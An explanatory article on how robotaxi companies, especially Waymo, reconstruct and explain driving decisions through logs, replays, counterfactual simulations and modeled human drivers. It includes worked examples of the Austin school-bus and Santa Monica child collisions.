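# How robotaxi companies explain driving decisions with recorded and reconstructed scenarios, and what regulators and riders can learn from them

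## How does a robotaxi decide what to do, and what does it record?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software together, does all the driving within set limits, such as one mapped city. The engineering body SAE International classifies this as Level 4 automation. Within its limits, the system has to manage its own failures and come to a safe stop, because nobody in the car is ready to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States and calls its ADS the Waymo Driver. In February 2026, its fleet of about 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

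When such a car hits someone or breaks a traffic law, investigators have no driver to question. The operator has to explain the event from the data that the car recorded, and four US public bodies may review what it comes up with:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected safety defects and oversees recalls.
- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates particular events, determines their probable cause and recommends changes.
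- The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to test and deploy driverless cars in that state.
- The California Public Utilities Commission approves passenger service, and admitted Waymo to four of its programs between July 2019 and August 2023.

### One decision, from sensor to brake

Suppose a Waymo car is driving down a city street at 25 mph in daylight when a woman steps off the curb into a marked crosswalk ahead.

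First, the sensors detect her. Cameras capture her outline and the painted stripes. Lidar measures her distance and three-dimensional shape by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Radar measures how fast she is moving and keeps working in rain and fog. Waymo (2026) also lists external microphones, which are mainly for detecting sirens and railroad crossings.

Meanwhile the software locates the car by matching the sensor data against a detailed map that Waymo made before it began service in the area. The map includes the crosswalk, so the system has its location even if a parked truck hides the stripes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map a "prior", a statistician's word for a starting assumption that new evidence can revise. Routing, the choice of streets between pickup and destination, determines only that the car should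 go straight at this moment.

Next the software groups the sensor readings into objects and labels them. It represents the woman as a box labeled "pedestrian". It then links each detection of her to the one before, building a track, which is a history of her position, direction and speed. The software uses the track and the surroundings to predict several ways she could move. She might keep walking, stop to let the car pass or step back onto the curb. Waymo says its software predicts many possible paths for each road user.

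Finally, the software plans a trajectory, which is a path together with the speed at each point along it. Continuing straight would conflict with several of the woman's predicted paths, so the ADS selects a trajectory that slows to a stop before the stripes and sends commands to the brakes and steering.

All of this happens on board within milliseconds, according to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), and then repeats with fresh data. A stop that feels like one decision to a passenger is therefore a long series of small ones, and there may be no single moment when the car decided. The stop also may not come from the planner, because Waymo fits independent collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car if the primary system fails to respond. The braking could look the same in both cases, from the back seat and on video.

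### Where people come in

Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant human gives to a driverless car. Waymo (2024) compared it to phoning a friend. The car's automated driving system (ADS) sends a question when a scene is ambiguous, keeps processing its surroundings while it waits, and can use or reject the reply. Waymo (2026) told Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies about the practice, that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide. About half of its agents work in the United States and the rest in the Philippines. Answers arrive within seconds on average, and the ADS resolves most of its questions before receiving one.

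A response that takes seconds would come far too late when a woman steps into the road, and Waymo states that it does not design remote assistance for avoiding collisions. If she instead stood at the curb by the crosswalk in a reflective vest, waving her arms, the ADS might query a remote agent about whether she was directing traffic.

Such an exchange can complicate any later explanation, as it did in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was loading students, and the ADS asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these facts as preliminary. An explanation could blame the agent's mistake,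 the software's failure to settle the question from its own sensors, or a design that let one wrong answer release the car. All three are true of the event, but they point to different repairs.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies, cites the incident as a reason to doubt the industry's assurance that an ADS will ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems fair. An ADS can reject advice only when it has enough evidence against it, and it asks for help when its evidence is unclear, so the assurance is likely to be weakest in the cases that reach an agent. The report also found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, and that Tesla, unlike Waymo, allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

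### How Waymo's current system differs from the textbook stages

The sequence of sensing, labeling, prediction and planning matches the way companies used to divide their software. Waymo (2021) still named perception, behavior prediction and planning as major parts of its system, each with its own machine-learning models. The sequence is still a good guide to what an ADS has to work out, but a much poorer guide to how Waymo's software now does it.

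Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design built around one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, with three main components. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces labeled objects. A "driving VLM" (vision-language model), which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road whose lanes are physically clear, and the VLM can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Both components feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce its behavior and do the driving.

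In the crosswalk case the encoder would carry most of the load, because Waymo considers VLMs too slow for real-time control.

How well a driving decision can be explained depends mostly on the form in which information passes between the components. Some of it is readable, such as objects, their attributes, and elements of the road. A readable result inside the ADS is called an intermediate output. The encoder also passes on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning the model learned during training. Waymo trains the components together, so an error in the final trajectory can change what the encoder learns to put into those lists. For example, the readable output might be "pedestrian, 20 meters, walking", while the embedding might also carry something about the tilt of the pedestrian's head. If the decoder braked earlier because of that tilt, nobody could tell from the readable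 output.

Waymo has not adopted a "pure end-to-end" system, in which a single model turns raw sensor data into steering commands with no readable steps required in between. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing such systems. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has acknowledged that the older modular approach was much easier to debug. He added that writing human values into explicit code had proved very hard.

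Waymo addresses the black-box problem with a separate validation layer on board. The layer checks every trajectory that the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. This helps with explanation as well as safety, since in principle a blocked trajectory comes with a reason. However, Waymo describes the layer as itself AI-based, and the world decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them, so it is unclear how independent the check is. The check also does not explain why the model preferred one trajectory among the acceptable ones.

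By Waymo's description, learned models now do nearly all of the interpreting, predicting and proposing, while human-specified structure remains in the maps, the readable objects and the limits that the validation layer enforces. Waymo has not published a list of those limits, how often the layer blocks a trajectory, or how much weight a signal from the VLM carries. In its letter to Markey, it also withheld incident-level logs, internal manuals and specific system boundaries as confidential business information. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) presented the company's 2025 description as an attempt to build trust after several deadly incidents involving pets. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president responsible for onboard software, told Axios that the 2026 post was meant to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving.

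### What a log can hold

A log is the car's time-stamped record of sensor data, internal outputs, commands and messages. Waymo has not published the format of its logs, so the table below lists what a system of this design could record in the crosswalk case, which may differ from what Waymo records.

| Stage | What the log can hold | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera images, lidar points, radar returns, sensor faults | Full-quality data from every sensor; whatever an obstacle hid |
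| Position and route | Estimated position, map version, planned route | Changes to the street since the last map update |
| Labeling and tracking | "Pedestrian", with her position and speed at each moment | Objects that the software never detected; the embeddings |
| Prediction | Her possible paths, perhaps with a likelihood for each | Why one path ranked above another |
| Planning and validation | The selected trajectory; perhaps blocked ones and the limit they broke | Options the model never generated; the weight of each factor |
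| Commands | Braking and steering commands, measured speed | Little, if the clocks agree |
| Remote assistance | The question, the answer and the time of each | What the agent noticed or overlooked |

The gaps are more serious toward the middle of the table. A log can have a nearly complete record of what the car did and a fairly good record of what its sensors detected, but only fragments of how the software got from the sensor data to the action.

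California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a recorder for the status and operation of the car's sensors during the 30 seconds before a collision. This requirement does not cover the car's predictions and plans, or events without a collision, such as a car driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Companies record much more for their own use. Waymo told Markey that it logs every interaction between a remote agent and a vehicle, and Aurora, Tesla and Zoox described similar records of their own remote sessions.

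Waymo also runs a model called the Critic over its driving logs to flag poor driving, since no human staff could review millions of miles a week. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the Driver would be "grading its own homework". But the Driver, the Critic and the simulator all derive from the same foundation model, so an error in how that model interprets a scene could in principle cause the Driver to drive poorly and the Critic to miss it.

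### Four ways to explain a stop

A scenario is a short stretch of driving, defined by the road, the road users, their movements and the car's actions. A scenario-based explanation shows, replays or re-runs the scenario in which the ADS made a driving decision, usually with a written account. Operators use four forms of this explanation.

The simplest is plain video or a replay, which plays a log back unchanged. In the crosswalk case, the operator would release camera footage of the woman stepping off the curb and the car stopping short of the stripes. Outsiders may have footage too. The Austin school bus, for example, had its own cameras.

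A composite rendering shows video synchronized with drawings of the ADS's planned path, its predictions for other road users, and speeds. In this case, the viewer would see a box around the woman, a line projecting her path across the lane, and the car's planned path shortening as it slowed. NHTSA has asked Waymo for such renderings along with the raw video.

Counterfactual simulation re-runs the scenario with one thing changed, such as the driver, the software or the speed. An operator might replace the automated driving system with a mathematical model of an attentive human driver and report that the modeled driver would have stopped a meter farther on, or would have hit her.

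The last form is a stated cause, the written reason an operator gives to the public or a regulator. In the crosswalk case, it might be "The vehicle braked because it predicted that the pedestrian would enter its lane." When a company recalls its software, it describes the defect and the remedy in a filing such as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which covers how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

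Only the written form names a cause, so it is the form that can most clearly be wrong. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision, rather than merely plausible ones. Suppose a cyclist had been riding through the crosswalk beside the woman. The video would look the same whether the planner braked for the cyclist or for her. If it braked for the cyclist, the rendering would still show the woman's predicted path crossing the lane, and the sentence about the pedestrian would be just as easy to believe, though it would be wrong.

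## How is a recorded drive turned into a replay or a simulation?

Replays and counterfactual simulations start from the same log and share the first four steps. The operator chooses a stretch of time, aligns the sensor data, rebuilds the scene and draws the ADS's intermediate outputs over it. For a simulation, the operator then changes one element and computes what would have followed. Each step involves a choice that can change a viewer's impression, even if nobody falsifies anything.

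In an example near miss, a robotaxi and the car behind it are both traveling at 10 m/s (22 mph), 12 m apart. The robotaxi brakes one second into the recording, and the other car brakes at two seconds. Both slow at 4 m/s² and stop 2 m apart.

### From log to replay

If a clip begins just as the robotaxi brakes, viewers see a human driver nearly run into it and may conclude that the human was following too closely. Ten seconds of earlier footage might show that the robotaxi had already braked twice for no visible reason. A clip that ends too soon can also leave out a second impact that followed the first.

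After choosing the time window, the operator has to put all the sensors on one clock. Cameras, lidar and radar take readings at different rates, so their timestamps rarely coincide. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a recorded drive into a simulation. The tool estimates the car's position at the instant of each camera frame by interpolating between the positions logged around that time. At 10 m/s, a clock error of a tenth of a second misplaces a car by a meter, half the final gap in the example. If the drawings run 0.2 seconds ahead of the video, the software will seem to have detected a pedestrian sooner than it did.

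Sometimes the only record of a drive is a video taken by someone else. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) estimates speeds in Chinese crash videos by counting the frames a car takes to pass between two reference points. At 30 frames per second, a car that covers 5 m in 15 frames is moving at 10 m/s. Miscounting by one frame changes the estimate to 9.4 or 10.7 m/s.

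A scene can be rebuilt simply by drawing labeled boxes on a map. Cam2Sim does more than this, taking the road layout from OpenStreetMap, a public map, and detecting parked cars from camera or lidar data. A person can then move, rotate, add or delete the boxes. This editing is sensible because detectors make mistakes, but it makes the result partly a record of what a person believes was there. If an engineer adds a parked car that the ADS missed, the rebuilt scene contains information that the ADS didn't have during the drive. On a 450-meter street in Munich, the team scored the match between the rebuilt and real scenes from 0 to 1 by dividing the area two shapes share by the total area they cover. The road scored 0.847 and the cars 0.577.

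Engineers add the intermediate outputs last, which produces a composite rendering. The log may hold several predicted paths for one pedestrian. Drawing only the most likely path makes the picture clear but hides the software's uncertainty, while drawing all of them shows the uncertainty but may make the picture hard to read. It matters even more whether the drawings show outputs that the car logged on the road or outputs that the operator computed later from the recorded sensor data. A newer version of the software might put a box around the pedestrian half a second earlier than the car did, and a viewer could not tell from the picture that the box was computed later.

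### Changing one element

The operator turns the replay into a simulation by changing one element and running the scene forward in small steps, often a tenth of a second each. At each step, the driving software receives the current scene and chooses a trajectory. A model of the vehicle then calculates how the car moves, and the other road users also move. The next step starts from the resulting scene. Engineers call this closed-loop simulation because the car's actions affect what its software receives next.

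The other road users can either keep to their recorded paths, whatever the robotaxi now does, or move as a model calculates they would react. Suppose new software makes the robotaxi brake at 0 seconds instead of 1 second. Braking at 4 m/s², either car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s (10² ÷ (2 × 4)). On its recorded path, the car behind travels 20 m before it brakes and 12.5 m while braking, or 32.5 m in all. It started only 12 m behind the robotaxi, which stops after 12.5 m, so it ends up 8 m past the robotaxi's rear bumper.

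| Run | Robotaxi brakes at | Follower brakes at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recording | 1 s | 2 s | 2 m gap |
| New software, follower on recorded path | 0 s | 2 s | 8 m overlap |
| New software, follower reacts after 1 s | 0 s | 1 s | 2 m gap |
| New software, follower reacts after 1.5 s | 0 s | 1.5 s | 3 m overlap |
| Later-braking software, follower on recorded path | 1.5 s | 2 s | 7 m gap |

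In the second row, the follower hits the robotaxi at 8 m/s, which would look like a serious crash on video, because the simulated follower brakes only after two seconds of brake lights. It copies the real driver, who saw no brake lights for the first second and took another second to brake. If the simulated follower reacted after one second, as the driver did in the recording, the cars would again stop 2 m apart. Since both cars brake equally hard, the final gap is 12 m minus 10 m for each second of delay, and they collide if the delay exceeds 1.2 seconds. Whether the new software "causes a crash" therefore depends on the reaction time assumed for the following driver.

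Recorded paths can also make software look better than it is. In the last row, the robotaxi brakes half a second later than it really did, yet the gap grows from 2 m to 7 m because the follower still brakes at 2 seconds, as it did in the recording. In this version, that is only half a second after the robotaxi's brake lights come on, which is faster than any real driver would have reacted.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested recorded paths in 2,636 scenarios where a self-driving car departs from its recorded behavior and other road users have to respond. When those road users kept to their recorded paths, the car was in at least one collision in 83.46% of the scenarios. This is not a rate for ordinary driving, because the researchers chose scenarios that required a reaction. When they replaced the recorded paths with six models that had learned road users' behavior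 from data, the average number of road users who collided with the car through their own fault fell from 0.98 per scenario to between 0.14 and 0.62.

The team kept only conflicts that reasonable behavior could avoid, but every model still produced some collisions, so some of these must be failures of the simulated humans. The model TrajTok produced about 0.01 collisions per scenario when it controlled every vehicle, including the self-driving car, and 0.14 when it had to respond to a car it did not control, as it must in any re-run of an incident.

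Letting other vehicles react can also increase the number of crashes. *REINS* (2026) tested two driving planners on recorded highway traffic, first with the other vehicles on their recorded paths, then with nearby vehicles switching to a standard car-following formula once an interaction began. The collision rate rose from 6.12% to 6.94% for one planner and from 12.78% to 15.36% for the other.

Giving the other car a fixed path loses little realism when that car is in front, because drivers seldom respond much to what is behind them. In Zhou's simulations, Baidu's Apollo software drove the rear car while the car ahead followed a predetermined path. A fixed path is least realistic for a car following a robotaxi, and robotaxis are often hit from behind.

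### Two early uses at Waymo

In 2018, a Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, took control when a car on the left moved toward his lane. He steered right and hit a motorcyclist who had just pulled out from behind to pass. Waymo stated in *The very human challenge of safe driving* that its technology "would have avoided the collision". In the company's simulation, the automated driving system slowed down and shifted slightly within its lane.

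The claim is plausible, since a car that stays in its lane is much less likely to hit a motorcycle in the next lane. But Waymo gave no speeds, distances or software version, and did not explain how the simulation moved the other car and the motorcycle. Readers therefore could not check whether slowing down, which worked in the simulation, would have avoided the merging car on the real road.

Two years later, Waymo published a much fuller account, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel, plus 65,000 miles without an operator from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. The operators sometimes took over to avoid a possible collision, so counting only real collisions would have made the ADS look safer than it was. Waymo's researchers therefore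 simulated what would have happened if the operators had left the ADS in control.

The researchers reported 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, including very minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car. The cars were in 20 real contacts, but the researchers counted two of these as simulated because the simulation without the operator's intervention came out worse. Another 27 takeovers led to contact only in simulation. Five of the eight most severe events were simulated.

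Each simulation began with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with its recorded sensor data. The ADS software then drove for a few seconds. At first, other road users kept to their recorded paths. If the car's simulated path overlapped with another road user's recorded path, the researchers replaced the recorded path with one generated by a model of human collision avoidance, which had a response time and limits on braking and steering. Over 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation.

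This procedure corrects the false collision in the second row of the table but not the false reassurance in the last. The models were used only after an overlap, so they could change a contact into a miss but not a miss into a contact. They also gave a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary. In the example, a follower with a fixed delay of 1 second always stops in time, and one with a delay of 1.5 seconds never does. Schwall and colleagues acknowledged that some of their simulated misses might have been real collisions if, say, the other driver had been distracted. They concluded that such simulations predict what could have happened but cannot establish exactly what would have happened. This wording was much more careful than the company's in 2018.

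In one case, the researchers deliberately kept the other car's recorded path. That car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night, and they assumed from its behavior that the driver was badly impaired or tired. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The assumption seems reasonable, and because the paper states it, readers can disagree with it.

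The researchers also used the software version that was on the car at the time. They thought using the latest version could be misleading, because Waymo had improved it with lessons from these same takeovers. Explaining a single incident requires the same caution, because only the original version can help show why the car acted as it did. A re-run with new software tests whether a fix works in a case the engineers already know about.

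### Why two runs can differ

A simulation may produce different results each time it runs, even with the same software and the same scene. The parts of a simulator often run at the same time, and when the computer is busy, a message between them may arrive slightly late. The driving software then acts on older data, and the resulting difference can grow over time.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) describes repeated runs of the same scenarios, with pedestrians and vehicles, in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Under some conditions, positions differed from the average by up to 59 cm, while the researchers considered up to 1 cm acceptable. The simulator stayed within 1 cm only when the computer was running at 75% of capacity or less and the run ended at the first vehicle collision.

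More recently, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, ran one simulation of a driverless race car 30 times and also got varying results. They traced the variation to computing times and to the program that solved the car's control problem. They then compared how far the car strayed sideways from its planned line in several vehicle models and in a real lap at Monza. The most detailed model was off by about 0.1 m on average and the worst by 0.3 to 0.4 m, an error of over 40%. All but one of the models tended to make the car's steering look more accurate than it had been. A race car at up to 267 km/h is an extreme case, and many of the errors shrank in gentler driving, but a few tens of centimeters can separate a near miss from a collision. An operator that runs a simulation many times can report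 how often the cars touched, but if it releases a video of only one run, viewers can't tell whether that run was typical.

### How realistic are the rebuilt scenes?

When a simulated car leaves the recorded path, the simulator has to produce the data its cameras and lidar would have captured from the new position. One method is reconstruction, often by Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft colored blobs fitted to the recorded images. A computer can then draw the scene from other positions. The other method is generation, in which a model trained on driving video produces new images.

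Jannussi and colleagues tested the first method on their Munich street, using a simple driving model that steered from camera images at a fixed 20 km/h. The model completed all three runs on the real street. With CARLA's ordinary graphics it failed all three, and never got beyond 23% of the route. With reconstructed images it completed all three, as it had on the real street, but the match was imperfect because the car was outside the driving corridor at 67.3% of the sampled points, by about half a meter on average. The test was also small and easy, with one street and no moving traffic in the reconstruction.

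The images alone can change how safe a system looks. *DecoupleGS* (2026) reports a test of one planner on real images and on images of the same driving from four simulators. The planner's average path error was 0.76 m with real images and between 0.82 and 1.15 m with simulated ones. Its minimum time to collision, a measure of how close it came to hitting something, was 3.5 seconds with real images and between 2.4 and 3.3 seconds with simulated ones.

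Generated video has similar problems. *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025), a study by researchers at Waymo and Google DeepMind, compared a planner's behavior on real videos and on generated versions with the same road layout and traffic. For each scene, the researchers sampled ten plans from each version and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance. They found no significant difference in 69.62% of scenes. Even perfect video would score only about 95%, because the test has a 5% false-alarm rate. The remaining gap is about a quarter of scenes, in which the planner responded to something in the generated video that was not in the original. The videos were only 128 pixels square, and newer generators may do better.

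Errors of this size matter less when engineers want to know which of several systems drives best. *Instant NuRec* (2026) compares two reconstruction methods over 140 scenes, with six trials of each. Both methods ranked the driving systems in the same order. Errors can cancel out over hundreds of runs or affect all the systems alike, but neither effect makes an explanation of a single crash more accurate.

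Areas that the sensors never observed are even harder to reconstruct. If a bus hid part of the street, the recording cannot show whether there was open road or another car behind it. Waymo (2026) notes that reconstructions break down visually when a simulated route differs too much from the original drive. It presents its own generator, the Waymo World Model, as a solution because it can fill in the missing parts realistically and produce lidar data as well as video. This is useful for training and testing, but in an explanation of a real event, it removes the visible gap that would have shown viewers that nobody knows what was there.

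A generator can even leave out things the car recorded. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) give the example of a red car emerging from a side street, and ask what the camera would have recorded if the self-driving car had accelerated instead. Generators usually receive only the new action and the video up to the moment of the change, so they have no information about the red car, which appears later, and may produce a convincing video without it. Such a video shows what could happen on a similar street, not what would have happened on this occasion. The team instead shifted the later recorded images to the new viewpoint and had the generator fill in only what was missing. In the CARLA simulator, where they could re-run the same world and check, this recovered much of what the generators had lost. The method works only over a second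 or so, before other people have time to react.

Some of the newest generators include those reactions. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) first predicts how nearby road users will respond to the car's action and then generates video to match. On average, its predicted positions were 1.03 m from the real ones on Waymo's public data and 0.73 m on another dataset, nuPlan, compared with 1.14 m and 0.98 m for the best earlier model tested. People who compared the videos preferred *ReactDrive*'s reactions 96.0% of the time. But an average error of 1 m is half the gap between the two cars in the example. The researchers could also measure the error only for actions the recorded cars actually took, because no recording exists of how the driver behind would have responded to braking that never happened.

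## What does a comparison with a simulated human driver show?

When a robotaxi hits someone, people want to know whether a human driver would have done better. A replay cannot show this because no human was driving, so the operator has to re-run the event in simulation with a model of an attentive human driver, called a reference driver model. Waymo did this after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. Five days later, it announced that an attentive human would have hit her at more than twice the robotaxi's speed.

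### The Santa Monica collision

The fullest public account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that draws on video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo car dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school. It then turned left onto 24th Street with no one inside and drove north. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the same intersection. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, moved toward its front and quickly crossed the road just behind the next vehicle, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was approaching from the other side of the Suburban at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

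Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* states that the company's technology detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision at 14 mph has over five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, the lower speed mattered a great deal to the girl. NTSB has published the 17 mph figure but no impact speed, so the 6 mph figure still comes only from Waymo.

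The car hit the girl in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. It was well under the limit at that point, but 17 mph would have been over the limit in the 15 mph zone, which it had left about two seconds earlier. NTSB has not published the car's speed inside that zone. The car may have stayed within the lower limit there, since gentle acceleration over the last 30 feet or so could have taken it from 15 to 17 mph.

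NHTSA opened an investigation, numbered PE26001, on the day Waymo made its claim. The opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what this car did after the impact.

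NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and NHTSA does not appear to have reached a conclusion either. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on November 9, 2026, mentions NHTSA's investigation but gives no outcome.

### How the modeled human reacts

Waymo's post does not name its model, but the description fits NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo (2022) introduced it as a model of an ideal state for human driving. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a consistent, always-attentive driver who "does not exist in the human population". NIEON is a demanding standard in that respect, since real drivers do things like glance at their phones.

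In simpler models, the human responds after a fixed time, such as one second. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping on highways use this approach. But that time has to be counted from the moment a hazard begins, which is often unclear in traffic. When a car edges out of a side street, nobody can say exactly when it became a hazard.

In 2022, Johan Engström and other Waymo researchers proposed a different starting point for measuring response time, which *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarizes. The modeled driver has expectations about what other road users will do. Response time is measured from the first evidence that contradicts those expectations, and the driver responds as that evidence builds up. When the car edges out, the evidence builds slowly, so the driver may respond well after the car first moves. When a child runs out from behind an SUV, the evidence becomes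 overwhelming in a fraction of a second, and the driver responds soon after first glimpsing the child.

The researchers can fit the response-time model to crashes and near-crashes from everyday driving, using events in which the driver was looking at the road when the conflict began. A second model then determines how the simulated driver brakes and steers. Scanlon and colleagues point out that how abruptly people brake depends on how urgent the situation is when they start, so using the same braking curve in every situation would be as unrealistic as using the same response time.

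A good fit to such data would show that the model resembles attentive people in general, but the model could still be wrong by a tenth or two of a second in a particular case. The peer review that Waymo cites covered the method, not its use in Santa Monica. To apply the method there, someone had to determine when the girl first became visible and what the modeled driver expected to see, and Waymo's post does not describe either choice. The expectations could matter a lot, because a driver who sees a line of cars outside a school at 8:30 a.m. may half expect a child to step out, and so need less evidence before braking.

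### What a quarter of a second is worth

Waymo published three speeds but no distances or times, so a rough estimate of the difference in braking requires an assumed braking rate. Suppose that the Waymo car and the modeled human both brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The braking distance is the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds, divided by twice the braking rate. The Waymo car then takes 3.2 m to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the modeled human takes 1.2 m to slow to 14 mph. The modeled human would therefore have started braking 2 m closer to the girl, a distance that a car covers in about 0.26 seconds at 17 mph.

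Waymo's claim may therefore depend on its system responding a quarter of a second sooner than the modeled human. That is plausible, since a computer doesn't have to move a foot to a pedal. But the result is very sensitive to small errors in timing. If the modeled human had braked a tenth of a second earlier, the impact speed would have been about 12 mph, and a tenth of a second later it would have been about 16 mph. Waymo gave a single approximate figure without a range. Some of the gap in impact speed could also come from gentler braking by the modeled human, which would make the difference in response time smaller.

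The starting speed has an even larger effect. The table below varies only the car's speed when the girl appears, with the same braking and 0.26-second gap. It assumes that she appears 3.2 m before the point of impact and that the faster responder brakes immediately.

| Speed when the girl appears | Faster responder | Slower responder |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 19 mph | Hits her at about 25 mph |
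| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.4 m short | Hits her at about 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 1.4 m short | Hits her at about 2 mph |

At 12 mph, even the slower responder almost stops in time. No driver responds instantly, so the girl must really have appeared somewhat farther away. With that extra distance, the slower responder would probably have stopped completely. A slower car might also have missed her without stopping. She was crossing from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had nearly cleared its path. A car that arrived a moment later could have passed behind her.

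Waymo's comparison leaves all of this out, because NIEON starts at the same speed as the Waymo car. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this, and divide safe driving into two parts. "Conflict avoidance" is ordinary defensive driving, such as leaving enough distance, obeying speed limits and allowing for blocked views. "Collision avoidance" is urgent braking or steering once a danger has appeared. NIEON covers only collision avoidance and takes its conflict avoidance from the system under test.

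This design is sensible for an engineer because it isolates and measures one skill. It is much less suitable as a public defense of a car that drove past a row of stopped vehicles outside a school. The choice of speed belongs to the first part, which the model copies from the Waymo car, so the modeled human would have driven at whatever speed the car chose.

### Was 17 mph too fast?

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the self-driving safety researcher Philip Koopman centers his criticism on the choice of human driver for the comparison. He argues that a robotaxi should be compared with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks, and that a child stepping out between cars at school drop-off is an ordinary event. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he added that such a driver would have slowed down beforehand or taken another route.

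Koopman raises the same objection to a statement by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, about a collision six days earlier. A driver had opened the door of a parked vehicle into the path of a Zoox car, and Zoox called the contact unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful human would have expected the door to open, and slowed down or moved over. Zoox did not release video, so outsiders could not judge its claim.

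He is right about what the model omits, but it is less clear whether he is right about the Santa Monica car. He wrote roughly a week after the collision, before the NTSB reported that the car was traveling 8 mph below the speed limit. The software may have slowed the car because of the school and the queue, or the car may have just turned a corner and still been accelerating toward 25 mph. The speeds the software was planning for the next few seconds could help show which explanation is right, but Waymo's post does not include them.

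William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defended the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He noted that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The first row of the table supports him, since a typical driver doing 25 mph might have seriously injured the girl.

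Riggs and Koopman have different human drivers in mind, one typical and one careful. Waymo's 14 mph figure is for a third, who is perfectly attentive and drives past the school at the same speed as the Waymo car.

Video would help settle the matter. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release it and include what the girl was doing before she emerged. The NTSB has since described her movements. A viewer would also want to see how much of the queue was visible from the car and whether other children were getting out.

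### A newer model that can slow down in advance

In June, Waymo (2026) announced a successor to NIEON called ReD, for "Reference Driver", alongside a paper in *Nature Communications* that its researchers wrote with Delft University of Technology. According to Waymo, NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD models the whole process. The simulated driver updates its beliefs as the scene changes, tracks its uncertainty about what others intend, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both.

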